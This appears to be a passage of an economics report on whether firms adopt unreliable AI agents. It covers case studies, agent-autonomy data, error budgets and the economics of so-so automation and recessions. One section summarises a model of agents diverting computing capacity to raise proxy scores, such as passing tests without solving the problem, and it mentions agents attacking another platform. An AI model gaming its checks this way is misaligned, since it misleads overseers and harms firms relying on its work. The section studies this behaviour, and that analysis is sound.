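Pan and colleagues conclude that agents reach production despite reliability problems because teams limit what the agents can do. In 16 of the 20 case studies, people had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It can decide how to carry out each step but not which steps to take. Another investigates faults in running software but can only write reports for engineers, not change the software. Only one agent could explore freely, and its team kept it in an isolated test environment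 with strict automatic checks.

Teams often release an agent to their own employees first, since mistakes there do less damage and an expert is close by. This reduces the loss from each error and raises the share of errors that someone catches, so teams can start using the agent without waiting for its error rate to fall.

A firm can't tell whether an agent meets its reliability threshold without knowing how often the agent fails and what the alternative costs. Yet only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no formal set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another. Such firms may be cautious, but they don't know whether they are cautious enough. The team behind the insurance agent learns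 about some errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

The sample also favours success, because it covers agents that worked well enough to reach users and teams that were willing to discuss them. A firm whose agent had failed badly, or that had stopped reviewing its agent's work, had little reason to volunteer. Survey respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events for agent developers. Pan and colleagues say their figures describe how practitioners approach the problem and are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The leading models at the time included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

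### Whether agents have gained autonomy since

Executives were cautious in mid-2025 too. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*, reports on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon's cloud business. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core processes, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks and 39% only in supervised or less important work. Yet only 12% felt that their risk controls were fully in place, although half the organisations were testing or exploring agents and 9% had fully deployed them.

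That reluctance may have weakened quickly. In a survey of chief product officers at large companies by the trade publication PYMNTS (2026), 98.3% refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025, but only 63.3% refused in November. The survey measured willingness, not what companies did. Still, reliability improved only slowly in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, so more reliable agents are unlikely to explain such a large change in three months.

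Records of actual use show a slower change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch stayed around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models appeared, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed.

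People also check the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving everything to stepping in when something goes wrong, which is close to the monitoring Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. This kind of monitoring protects the firm only if users notice what has gone wrong.

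Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. But human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest (87%). Claude classified the actions without seeing whether someone reviewed the work later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change, so the share of irreversible actions may be higher in other kinds of work.

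Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study, covers about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Novices typically got about five actions from each instruction and experts about 12. This fits the case for restraint, because agents had more freedom when the person supervising them was better able to judge the result. However, restraint would matter most in sessions that ran without a person taking part, and the study leaves these out, though Anthropic says they are a substantial share of activity.

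### Errors as an ordinary cost

Firms that accept errors as a cost don't need to wait for reliable agents. Employers already tolerate some mistakes, because preventing every one would cost more than the mistakes do. Software companies set an error budget, an agreed amount of failure allowed for a service over a given period.

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large online services, explains how this works. Suppose managers decide that a service should answer 99.999% of queries correctly each quarter. The other 0.001% is the error budget. If a fault causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail, it uses a fifth of the budget. Developers can keep releasing new features, each of which might break something, until the budget runs out. Releases then stop, and engineers work to make the service more dependable.

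Google avoids making a service more reliable than it needs to be, because one improvement can cost 100 times as much as the one before. In its example, a service earns $1 million and succeeds on 99.9% of requests. Raising the success rate to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

This calculation counts only Google's revenue. If every dollar of lost revenue comes with three dollars of harm to users, the improvement is worth $3,600 to everyone combined. At a cost of $2,000, Google would have no financial reason to make it, even though the benefits exceed the cost. Contracts with penalties can give Google more reason to improve reliability. For its business email and documents, Google describes contracts in which it promises customers 99.9% availability and pays penalties if it falls short.

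A firm could also give an agent an error budget. In the running example, it might assign the agent 1,000 tasks a month and allow 200 errors. At that rate, the agent still costs less than a person after all losses are counted. If the agent exceeds 200 errors, the firm returns the work to people until someone fixes the problem.

An agent's errors are hard to count. Google has a monitoring system, separate from its developers, that records failed requests, but a firm using an agent can count only the mistakes that someone finds. Suppose its checkers find 20 errors in every 100 tasks. If the firm believes they catch 80% of errors, it will estimate an error rate of 25% and keep the agent. But if they catch only half, the actual rate is 40% and the agent costs more than twice as much as a person. Misreporting makes a firm more likely to underestimate the error rate, because it hides the errors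 that the budget is meant to limit.

Error budgets also suit small, frequent failures better than rare disasters. Google distinguishes between a fault that stops profile pictures from loading and one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and would consider shutting down the whole service while it repairs the second. A firm whose agent can delete files or send payments needs similar rules for errors that no budget should allow.

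Someone must also have the authority to enforce the error budget. Google's system depends on its reliability engineers being able to stop a launch. In a firm trying to cut costs, the person who can withdraw an agent may be the manager who promised the savings, and who therefore has a reason to keep it running.

### Comparing agents with people

People often defend flawed machines by saying that humans make mistakes too. Human error does raise the error rate that a firm can accept from an agent, but in the running example most of the tolerance comes from the saving on wages. If the person in that example never made a mistake, the break-even error rate would fall only from 32% to 25%. If the person made mistakes on 10% of tasks, it would rise to about 61%, so a firm that relies on this argument needs to know how often its own staff make mistakes.

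It also needs to compare the two on similar work. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* explains that a fair test of driverless cars requires data on their miles driven, crashes and locations, along with the record of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough detail. Similarly, in office work, if an insurer gives an agent the simple claims and leaves the difficult ones to people, the agent may have a lower error rate without being better at the job.

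Machines and people also recover from mistakes differently. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out that a driver who illegally passes a school bus may or may not learn from it, whereas one well-tested software update can correct thousands of cars. But shared software can also spread a fault. Noema reports that Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving after several malfunctioned. Waymo's decision supports the view that firms hold agents back. The size of the recall also shows why average error rates can mislead, since a hundred copies of an agent can all make the same mistake in the same week, which a hundred employees rarely do.

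### How prices might discourage agents from cheating

Managers may not be the only restraint on agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines whether prices could discourage agents from neglecting their work. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views in the paper are Pinter's own.

In the model, a firm gives an agent computing capacity A. The agent spends some of it on useful work and diverts the rest, b, to raising a proxy score, for example by passing software tests without solving the real problem. A sincere attempt that fails still counts as useful work, so the model covers cheating and not ordinary mistakes. The agent chooses b to maximise

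m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the firm's profit from useful work and f(b) is the proxy score, which rises more slowly as b grows. The remaining term, m, is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss across the whole economy. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score.

Wages affect how much capacity agents divert. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees. The model fixes the number of workers, so wages fall until firms hire them all. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. In Pinter's illustrative economy, halving useful capacity lowers wages by about 13% and makes an extra unit of useful work about 74% more valuable. Scarcity alone would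 make it 59% more valuable, and the fall in wages accounts for the rest. Output and profit still fall, so price changes only partly offset the damage, and they do so only because the agent's objective includes the firm's profit.

Shared risk weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion by any agent makes a loss across the economy more likely, according to

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where q is the probability of the loss, X is total diversion and ξ is how sensitive the risk is to diversion. One reason for this assumption is that a firm's agents can harm other firms, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A loss reduces profits but leaves the proxy score unchanged. As the risk rises, useful work therefore becomes less rewarding relative to the score, so agents divert more and raise the risk further.

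This feedback can produce very different results with the same agents and technology. In one example, agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. Heavy diversion makes a loss likely, which makes heavy diversion the best choice for every agent, and no single firm can change that. The feedback disappears if a loss reduces the proxy score as much as it reduces profits.

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. Catalini, Hui and Wu argued that firms verify too little because other firms share the benefit. Pinter identifies an effect that pushes firms to verify too much. Each owner decides how much to verify as if wages will stay the same. But when every owner verifies more, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents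 go back to diverting some capacity, and owners get less from verification than they expected. Firms would buy slightly too much verification if they shared no risk, but when they do share risk, verification also protects other firms, so firms might buy too much or too little.

Firms can still spend too much on AI compared with what they spend on checking it. In the model with shared risk, everyone would benefit if firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification.

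The model's numbers come from AI-generated estimates, not observations of real agents. Pinter asked four AI models for three assessments each of a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central estimates implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a shared loss. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion was largely an assumption in those estimates. The AI models also supplied 36 other scenarios, two of which implied chances of loss of about 68% and 83%. Pinter's model also can't be used to predict whether a firm would choose an agent over a person, because firms in it can't produce anything without AI.

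### What would count against this view

If failures restrain firms, agents should gain autonomy when tests on the firm's own work show that they have become more reliable, and lose it after they fail. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that many firms began cautiously and some users then gave agents more freedom, but not that measured reliability determined when they did so. Firms that loosen controls only because nothing has gone wrong yet would count against the view, especially where errors take a long time to surface.

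Anyone who argues that an agent's errors are worth accepting needs to say in advance how many would be too many. Otherwise, they can justify almost any error rate afterward by assuming that each error does little harm. Google lets teams loosen a reliability target that is slowing down new features, so changing an error budget (the amount of error a firm allows) isn't necessarily bad judgment. But if a firm raises the budget whenever its agent exceeds it, without new evidence about the losses, the budget doesn't limit the agent's errors.

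Either argument holds only if the firm bears the losses soon enough to change its decision, for example through complaints, lawsuits, lost customers or the cost of rehiring people after a failed round of AI layoffs. Firms must also stay cautious under financial pressure. Pan and colleagues asked practitioners why they had built their agents, and 80% of those who answered cited higher productivity. But the study didn't separate firms that urgently needed savings from those that could afford to wait, so it can't show whether firms would stay cautious in a downturn.

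## Whether firms adopt automation that barely pays

Earlier machines offer some evidence on whether firms act on small savings, such as the $4.60 that the agent with a 40% error rate saves on a $21 task. So-so automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity very little, seems to have been common in the United States since 1980. But a machine can add almost nothing to the economy and still save its owner a lot, so firms that adopt so-so automation aren't always acting on small savings.

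### Why a small saving can displace many workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that a firm gives to workers or machines. In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) explains that to produce a car, a firm has to design it, buy parts, assemble them and weld them. When a machine takes over the welding, welders have fewer tasks left to do, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect. There is also a productivity effect: welding becomes cheaper, so the economy produces more and firms want more workers for the remaining tasks.

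The displacement effect depends on how many tasks machines take over, while the productivity effect also depends on how much each machine saves. In the model, a machine that can do a task does it exactly as a worker would, so the firm compares only their costs and hands over the whole task even if the machine is a cent cheaper. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks At Work*, point out that a small cost advantage can therefore move a great deal of work to machines for only a small gain in productivity. For a small set of tasks, the gain is roughly

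rise in productivity = labour's share of costs × share of workers' tasks automated × saving per task

Suppose wages make up 60% of an economy's costs, a worker costs $20 per task, and a new machine can do a tenth of workers' tasks.

| | Machine that saves 2% | Machine that saves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $19.60 | $10 |
| Share of workers' tasks lost | 10% | 10% |
| Rise in productivity | 0.12% | 3% |
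| Rise in average wages | 0.2% | 5% |

Both machines displace the same amount of work, but one adds 25 times as much to productivity as the other. The average wage rises even with the 2% machine, because markets in the model are competitive and the savings eventually reach workers as a whole. The workers who lost their tasks can still end up with lower wages, but according to Restrepo, only if they can't move easily into other work and the machine saves little.

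A firm still has reason to buy the 2% machine, because the firm saves 40 cents per task and doesn't pay for the displaced worker's search for another job.

### What happened to demand for US workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used industry data to infer how much work machines had taken from people and how much new work had appeared. They attribute slow employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks for workers, and slower productivity growth. Widespread so-so automation would produce both faster displacement and weak productivity growth. However, productivity can slow for many reasons, and the industry data don't show how much any machine saved.

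In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu and colleagues compare 500 groups of US workers, defined by traits such as age, gender and race, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours worked per adult fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. These comparisons show which workers fell behind, but they leave out any productivity gain that all the groups shared, so they can't show whether the machines were barely worth buying.

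### Replacing workers who earn more than they could elsewhere

Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere. A union contract or a licensing rule may keep the wage high, or an employer may pay extra to discourage slacking. Economists call this extra pay a rent, a term that excludes higher pay for rare skills or unpleasant work.

A firm deciding whether to automate a job compares the machine's cost with the worker's wage. For the economy, the machine's cost should instead be compared with what the worker could produce in another job, because the economy gains that output when the worker moves. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate that the US jobs lost to automation between 1980 and 2016 paid about 35% more than the workers could have produced elsewhere. At the same ratio, a worker who costs $20 per task could produce about $14.81 of output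 in another job in the same time.

| Cost of the machine per task | Firm's saving | Economy's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $19.60 (2% below the wage) | $0.40 | −$4.79 |
| $14 (30% below the wage) | $6 | +$0.81 |
| $10 (50% below the wage) | $10 | +$4.81 |

With the $14 machine, the firm saves $6, but $5.19 of that is pay the worker loses, so the economy gains only 81 cents. Firms also have the strongest reason to automate the jobs with the largest rents, because those wages cost them the most.

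Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the 35% in two ways. If machines take the jobs with rents, wages within an affected group should fall most among its better-paid members, and the largest falls were between the 70th and 95th percentiles. They also estimated the rent in each job directly, using pay differences between industries and occupations, the pay that laid-off workers lost when they found new jobs, and how rarely people quit. These measures gave figures from 19% to about 45%.

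They then calculated that cheaper production raised US productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but that the loss of jobs with rents offset 90% of that, leaving a gain of 0.3%. The offset would have been 60% if the lost jobs had paid only 20% extra, while at 50% extra, automation would have reduced productivity.

However, the calculation assumes that every kind of automation cut costs by 30%. Acemoglu and Restrepo took that figure from industrial robots and applied it to all machines and software because they had no comparable data for the rest. In the example above, a 40% saving would raise the economy's gain from $0.81 to $2.81, while a 20% saving would turn it into a loss of $1.19. The result also assumes that wages don't fully adjust. If workers could keep their jobs by giving up the extra pay, the firm would have no reason to buy a machine that cost more than $14.81.

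A machine that cuts costs by 30% is well worth it to the firm, even if it does little for anyone else. The agent with a 40% error rate saves the firm about 22%, which is not much less. In *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, Dizikes (2026) quotes Acemoglu as saying, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." Dizikes gives the example of call-centre technology that makes a business less productive but more profitable because it reduces wages.

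### Taxes that favour machines

Taxes can also make a machine cheaper for the firm than it is for the economy. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the US tax system has pushed automation beyond the level that is best for society. A Brookings summary of an early draft, published under the same title (2020), gives effective tax rates of more than 28.5% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. The rate on equipment fell largely because Congress let firms deduct more of a machine's cost at once instead of over its useful life.

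For simplicity, suppose both taxes are a share of what the firm pays. The worker's $20 then includes $5.70 in tax, while the machine's $19.60 includes $0.98. The firm saves 40 cents by automating, but the government collects $4.72 less. Without the taxes, the worker would cost $14.30 and the machine $18.62, so the firm would keep the worker.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. Their draft estimated a 6.5% rise in employment, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Congress has since moved tax policy in the opposite direction with the 2025 tax act, which restored the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The Tax Foundation, a tax-policy think tank, notes that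 the change is permanent.

The Tax Foundation objects that the argument leaves out the productive work displaced workers can do next. In the example, if the displaced worker moves straight into another $20 job, the government collects its $5.70 again and the loss disappears. The harm therefore depends on how long displaced workers go without comparable work. For agents, the tax on labour probably matters more than the deduction for equipment, because a firm that rents an agent by the month has no machine to write off.

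### Firms that bought robots

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the idea that automation adds little. Restrepo reviews a study of French manufacturers from 2011 to 2014, in which firms that used robots increased their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) by 20% and their employment by 10%. Average wages didn't change, so the share of value added that went to workers fell by 4.3 percentage points. Spanish and Danish manufacturers that adopted robots also employed about 10% more people, and their sales rose by 25% and 20% respectively.

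A firm that automates can hire more people if lower costs let it win enough customers. In Restrepo's version of the task model, the change in a firm's employment relative to firms that don't automate is

change in jobs = (ε − λ) × reduction in costs − share of workers' tasks automated

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, and λ how readily the firm shifts spending from one task to another when their costs change. Suppose ε is 5, λ is 0.5 and either machine takes over a tenth of the workers' tasks. If wages are 60% of the firm's costs, the machine that saves 50% per task cuts total costs by 3%, so sales grow by 12% and the firm has 3.5% more jobs. The machine that saves 2% per task cuts total costs by 0.12%, so sales grow by about half a percent and the firm loses 9.5% of its jobs.

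By this reasoning, the French, Spanish and Danish firms bought machines that saved them far more than 2%. But Restrepo warns that firms that adopt robots may already have been growing faster than their competitors, or may have bought the robots when demand was high, so some of the growth may have come before the robots. He also warns that higher sales per worker do not prove higher productivity, since replacing workers with machines raises sales per worker even if the machines save almost nothing.

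These firms grew partly at their competitors' expense, so the total number of jobs may still have fallen. If a firm with 100 employees hires ten more while rivals with 900 employees shed 4% of theirs, the industry loses 26 jobs. Studies of whole industries and regions capture more of these effects on competitors. In the United States, going from no robots to ten per thousand workers raised an industry's value added by 12.5% but cut its employment by 6.25%. In Germany, each extra robot removed about two manufacturing jobs from a region, but young workers found jobs in business services and total employment didn't fall.

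The firm studies can also be right about profits even if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right that the economy as a whole gains little. A robot that replaces a well-paid welder may save the manufacturer 30%, which it can use to cut prices and expand. If most of that saving was rent, meaning pay above what the welder could earn elsewhere, the welder's loss cancels most of the gain, but that loss doesn't appear in the manufacturer's sales or employment.

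### Self-checkout and Tesla's assembly plant

Supermarket self-checkout is a better example of automation that barely pays the firm itself. In an interview for Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, published by MIT's business school, Acemoglu says the kiosks are slow, scan poorly and get stuck all the time. He thinks stores don't lose money on them but gain very little. This is an economist's judgement, as he gives no figures for what a kiosk costs, saves or loses.

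At a self-checkout kiosk, shoppers do some of the work a cashier used to do. Suppose the kiosk saves the store 50 cents of a cashier's time but takes the shopper three extra minutes, worth $1 at $20 an hour. The store gains, although the store and the shopper together lose 50 cents. Acemoglu makes a similar point about automated phone lines, which he says are unpopular and often fail to solve the caller's problem. He notes that US airlines, which don't face much competition, keep investing in them.

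Tesla tried something more ambitious, the full automation of its California assembly plant, but reversed course after delays and malfunctions. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, later admitted that the attempt was a mistake. Acemoglu blames hype for leading the company to overestimate what the machines could do. Unlike the supermarkets, Tesla bore much of the cost in its own production, which gave it more reason to stop. But these are two cases picked by one economist, and they differ in many other ways.

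Acemoglu also says that some firms adopt a technology before it is profitable because they expect to collect data, improve the technology and get ahead of competitors. Such a firm might use an agent that falls short of even the firm's own threshold, treating the loss as an investment. The cost comparison omits these future gains because it covers only the cost of today's tasks.

### When weak automation makes an economy poorer

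In the standard task framework, without rents or distorting taxes, even automation that barely pays makes the economy slightly richer. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) show in *Immiserizing Automation* that it can make the economy poorer in the long run if machines take over the junior work that gives people experience.

Their workers live for two periods and choose between two careers. A traditional job pays the same throughout. A modern career starts with junior work, which pays less but gives the experience needed for better-paid senior work. Modern output is

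S^α × (J + k)^(1 − α)

where S is senior labour, J is junior labour, k is the work of machines that can replace juniors, and α is the weight of senior work. Once firms use the machines, junior pay falls to what a machine costs. Senior pay rises, because each experienced worker now has more junior work to build on.

The table applies their wage formulas with α set to two thirds, a value they also use. The dollar amounts are invented, and the last row assumes that a young worker values a dollar of senior pay at 80 cents.

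| | No machines | Machine 2% cheaper than a junior | Machine 50% cheaper than a junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior pay | $30,000 | $29,400 | $15,000 |
| Senior pay | $60,000 | $60,609 | $84,853 |
| Total | $90,000 | $90,009 | $99,853 |
| Value to a young worker | $78,000 | $77,887 | $82,882 |

The 2% machine leaves total pay almost unchanged but delays it, which makes the modern career slightly less attractive. Some people who were close to indifferent take traditional jobs instead. Output falls because those people would have produced more over their lives in a modern career, which has to pay more in total to make up for the wait. The 50% machine also delays pay, but it raises the total enough to make up for the delay.

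Asriyan and colleagues prove that, in their model, when automation is only just cheap enough to adopt, using it for junior work always lowers output in the long run and leaves everyone in a modern career worse off, and possibly all other workers too. Sufficiently productive automation raises both output and welfare. Even when output eventually falls, it rises at first, while the economy still has the senior workers it trained before automation. Those workers gain from higher senior pay without having accepted lower junior pay, so any policy that prevents the long-run fall must make someone worse off.

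This can happen even if firms make no mistakes and don't neglect training. Catalini, Hui and Wu also expected experience to become scarcer, but in Asriyan and colleagues' model the shortage comes from young people's career choices. Using US Census data on robots and software, Asriyan and colleagues find that employment fell more in industries where automation was concentrated in junior tasks. That supports their account of career choices, but it doesn't show that automation has reduced total output.

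### Low gains and unreliable machines

Automation that barely pays still makes the firm some money, but nearly all of this evidence concerns machines that do the job properly. The task framework assumes that they do, by treating a welding robot as a perfect substitute for a welder. The studies of rents, taxes and robots measure wages, jobs and sales, and don't report how often the machines made mistakes.

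Two kinds of automation can save a firm the same amount but have different effects on the total cost to everyone. In the running example, a person costs the firm $21 per task if it bears a quarter of each loss, and costs everyone combined $24. A machine that costs $19.58 to run and makes no more errors than the person would save the firm 42 cents, or 2%, and save everyone combined the same amount. An agent that costs $1 to run and $5 to check would also save the firm 42 cents if its error rate were about 56%, but it would cost everyone combined about $37.40, which is $13.40 more than the person.

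A firm that looked only at its own costs would value a reliable machine and an unreliable agent equally if both saved it the same amount. Real firms may prefer the reliable machine because it carries less risk, but we can't tell from the history of so-so automation how much that matters to them. The closest case is self-checkout, where, according to Acemoglu, the kiosks do the job worse than cashiers and stores keep them anyway. The comparison is limited, though, because shoppers notice a jammed scanner immediately, while an agent's mistake may go unnoticed for months.

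## Whether downturns speed up automation

A firm may ignore a small saving from automation for years and then pursue it in a recession. In the United States, nearly all the fall in routine jobs since 1990 came in or around recessions. These jobs consist mostly of tasks that follow set procedures, such as clerical and assembly work. But research on Western Europe, and on how quickly firms adopt new technology, suggests that downturns slow automation. The US evidence also shows only when firms replaced people, not how reliable the replacements had to be.

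### Why a slump could speed automation or slow it

While staff install a system and learn new procedures, they aren't serving customers. A business loses fewer sales to this interruption during a downturn, when it has fewer customers to serve. Economists call theories built on this idea "pit-stop" theories, after the stops that racing cars make for new tyres.

Suppose a firm would have to stop work for four weeks to install a new system. All the figures here are invented.

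| | Normal times | Short slump | Long slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost per week of disruption | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of four weeks' disruption | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Saving over the system's life | $300,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Gain or loss from automating | −$100,000 | +$100,000 | −$50,000 |

The firm automates only in the short slump. Disruption costs just as little in the long slump, but the system would have less work to do and so would save less money.

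Downturns also make layoffs easier. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, review research suggesting that people think it fairer for an employer to dismiss staff after an outside shock than on its own initiative. A firm that is already cutting jobs can therefore make changes it avoided in better years. Recessions may also shift managers' attention from growth to efficiency. They may also close firms that use old methods, freeing workers and money for firms that use newer ones.

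Other effects of a recession work against automation. Firms that rely on outside finance to pay for new systems find it harder to get. Those that can't predict their sales often put off investing until they can. Weak demand also gives a firm less reason to expand, and firms often bring in new technology when they expand.

Economists date recessions by falling output and income, so a fall in share prices alone isn't a recession. If share prices drop while sales hold up, a firm may struggle to raise money, but four weeks of disruption will cost it as much as before, so the pit-stop argument wouldn't apply.

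### Routine jobs in US recessions

Jaimovich and Siu (2012), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, used monthly US survey data from 1967 to 2017 to track the share of the adult population in routine jobs. The share was fairly steady until the late 1980s, then fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017. Three recessions and the six months after each accounted for 88% of the fall, though they made up only about a fifth of the period.

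Recessions had always hit routine jobs hardest. After 1990, though, the jobs stopped coming back.

| Recession (year it ended) | Routine jobs as a share of all jobs lost | Months after the recession until total employment stopped falling |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 97% | 6 |
| 1975 | 97% | 4 |
| 1982 | 145% | 2 |
| 1991 | 89% | 17 |
| 2001 | 91% | 23 |
| 2009 | 94% | 23 |

The figure for 1982 is above 100% because other kinds of employment grew while routine jobs disappeared. Jaimovich and Siu calculate that if routine jobs had recovered after the last three recessions as they did after the earlier ones, total employment would have started growing again within five to seven months. The decline of manufacturing accounts for only 37% of the lost routine jobs, so it doesn't explain the pattern.

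The same thing happened within states. In the median state that had a recession around 2009, routine jobs made up 93% of the jobs lost. Two years after the recession ended, total employment had risen in only eight of the 35 states affected.

These figures show when people lost their jobs, but not when firms adopted the technology. Suppose a firm buys software during an expansion that lets 90 clerks do the work of 100, but keeps all 100 because it dislikes layoffs. In the next recession it cuts the number to 80, and afterwards it rehires ten. The ten jobs that never return were lost in the recession, which hastened the layoffs but had no effect on when the firm bought the software. Jaimovich and Siu rely on earlier research for the claim that technology is the main reason routine jobs are declining, so their own data can't rule out this possibility.

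They also cite a 2018 model by Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel in which firms do adopt new technology and workers learn new skills mostly during downturns, because both give up less by doing so then. Recessions become deeper as a result, but the economy moves to the new technology sooner. The model shows that the pit-stop argument can work across a whole economy, provided that lost output is what holds firms back.

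### What US employers asked for after the Great Recession

Job advertisements show more closely how firms changed the work itself. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) analysed nearly 100 million online advertisements from 2007 and 2010–2015 in 381 US metropolitan areas. They used each area's earlier mix of industries to estimate how badly the Great Recession of 2007–2009 should have hit it, so that local events such as migration wouldn't distort the measure. They then compared a hard-hit area, at the 90th percentile, with a lightly hit one, at the 10th.

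By 2010, the share of advertisements that specified a level of education had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit area. The extra rise was 5.0 points for experience and about two points each for computer skills and for cognitive skills such as research and problem-solving. Most of the difference lasted, and in 2015 the gap for education was still 4.1 points.

Detroit and Pittsburgh illustrate the result. Employers in both cities asked for similar skills in 2007. By 2010, requirements for education and experience had risen by nearly ten points more in Detroit, which the recession hit much harder. Detroit's requirements stayed high through 2015, even though unemployment in both cities had returned to its earlier level.

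Employers raised their requirements within occupations, so the increase didn't come from a shift towards more skilled jobs. Nearly half of it came from firms that advertised both before and after the recession. Much of the rest came from new advertisers, which asked for more than the firms that had stopped advertising. Hershbein and Kahn think this may partly reflect weaker firms closing and more modern ones replacing them, but they can't observe closures directly, and a firm that stops advertising may only have stopped hiring.

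They interpret the pattern as a sign that the recession sped up automation, since computers take over routine tasks and leave work that needs more skill. Two other results support this interpretation. Firms in hard-hit areas increased their use of personal computers faster than firms elsewhere, and firms that invested more in equipment were more likely to ask for more skill.

Sasser Modestino, Shoag and Ballance used a version of the same data but argue that employers became choosier simply because so many skilled people were looking for work, and relaxed again as the labour market improved. Hershbein and Kahn reply that this account depends heavily on a brief dip in 2012. In their own longer data, a typical firm kept 60–70% of the increase in requirements it had made by 2010. An employer might also keep asking for a degree out of habit, so this persistence alone doesn't prove that the work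 had changed, and the computer purchases are better evidence.

The recession affected office and factory jobs differently. In production work, hard-hit areas had more layoffs and lasting job losses, but the skills employers wanted did not particularly change. In clerical, administrative and sales work, the same areas had only slightly more layoffs than other areas and no greater loss of jobs, but employers asked for more skill and wages grew a little faster. Office work is closer to what firms now give to AI agents, so a downturn might reduce the routine tasks in each office job before it reduces the number of office jobs.

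Comparing areas also can't show how much the recession changed the country as a whole. Nationally, the share of advertisements with an education requirement rose from 34% in 2007 to an average of 57% in 2010–2015. Hershbein and Kahn remove that national rise from their estimates because it could have many causes, including changes in which firms advertise online.

### Recessions in other developed countries

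If technology explains why US employment now recovers slowly after recessions, it should have a similar effect in other rich countries, where firms could buy the same computers and robots. Graetz and Michaels (2017) tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, using data on 28 industries and 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011.

Across all the countries together, they found that output recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries with many routine tasks and industries where robots could do more of the work did no worse in recoveries after 1985 than in earlier ones. Employment among workers with mid-level education, who hold many of the routine jobs, didn't recover more slowly either.

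The one partial exception was that industries that relied heavily on computers and communications equipment added jobs more slowly in the first year after recent recessions, though not in the second. When Graetz and Michaels ran the same tests on the United States alone, they did find slower recoveries, especially in industries with a lot of routine work. They therefore confirm Jaimovich and Siu's finding for the United States but doubt that technology alone can explain it.

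Jaimovich and Siu interpret the international evidence differently. In 14 European countries, employment in the year after a recession rose by an average of 1.44 times the amount lost for recessions before 1990. For recessions since then, it fell further, by 0.73 times the original loss. But this ratio can be unstable when a recession destroys few jobs, and the figures before 1990 vary widely. Graetz and Michaels measured growth in hours worked, without dividing by the earlier loss, and split their data at 1985. Jaimovich and Siu conclude that the link outside the United States needs more study.

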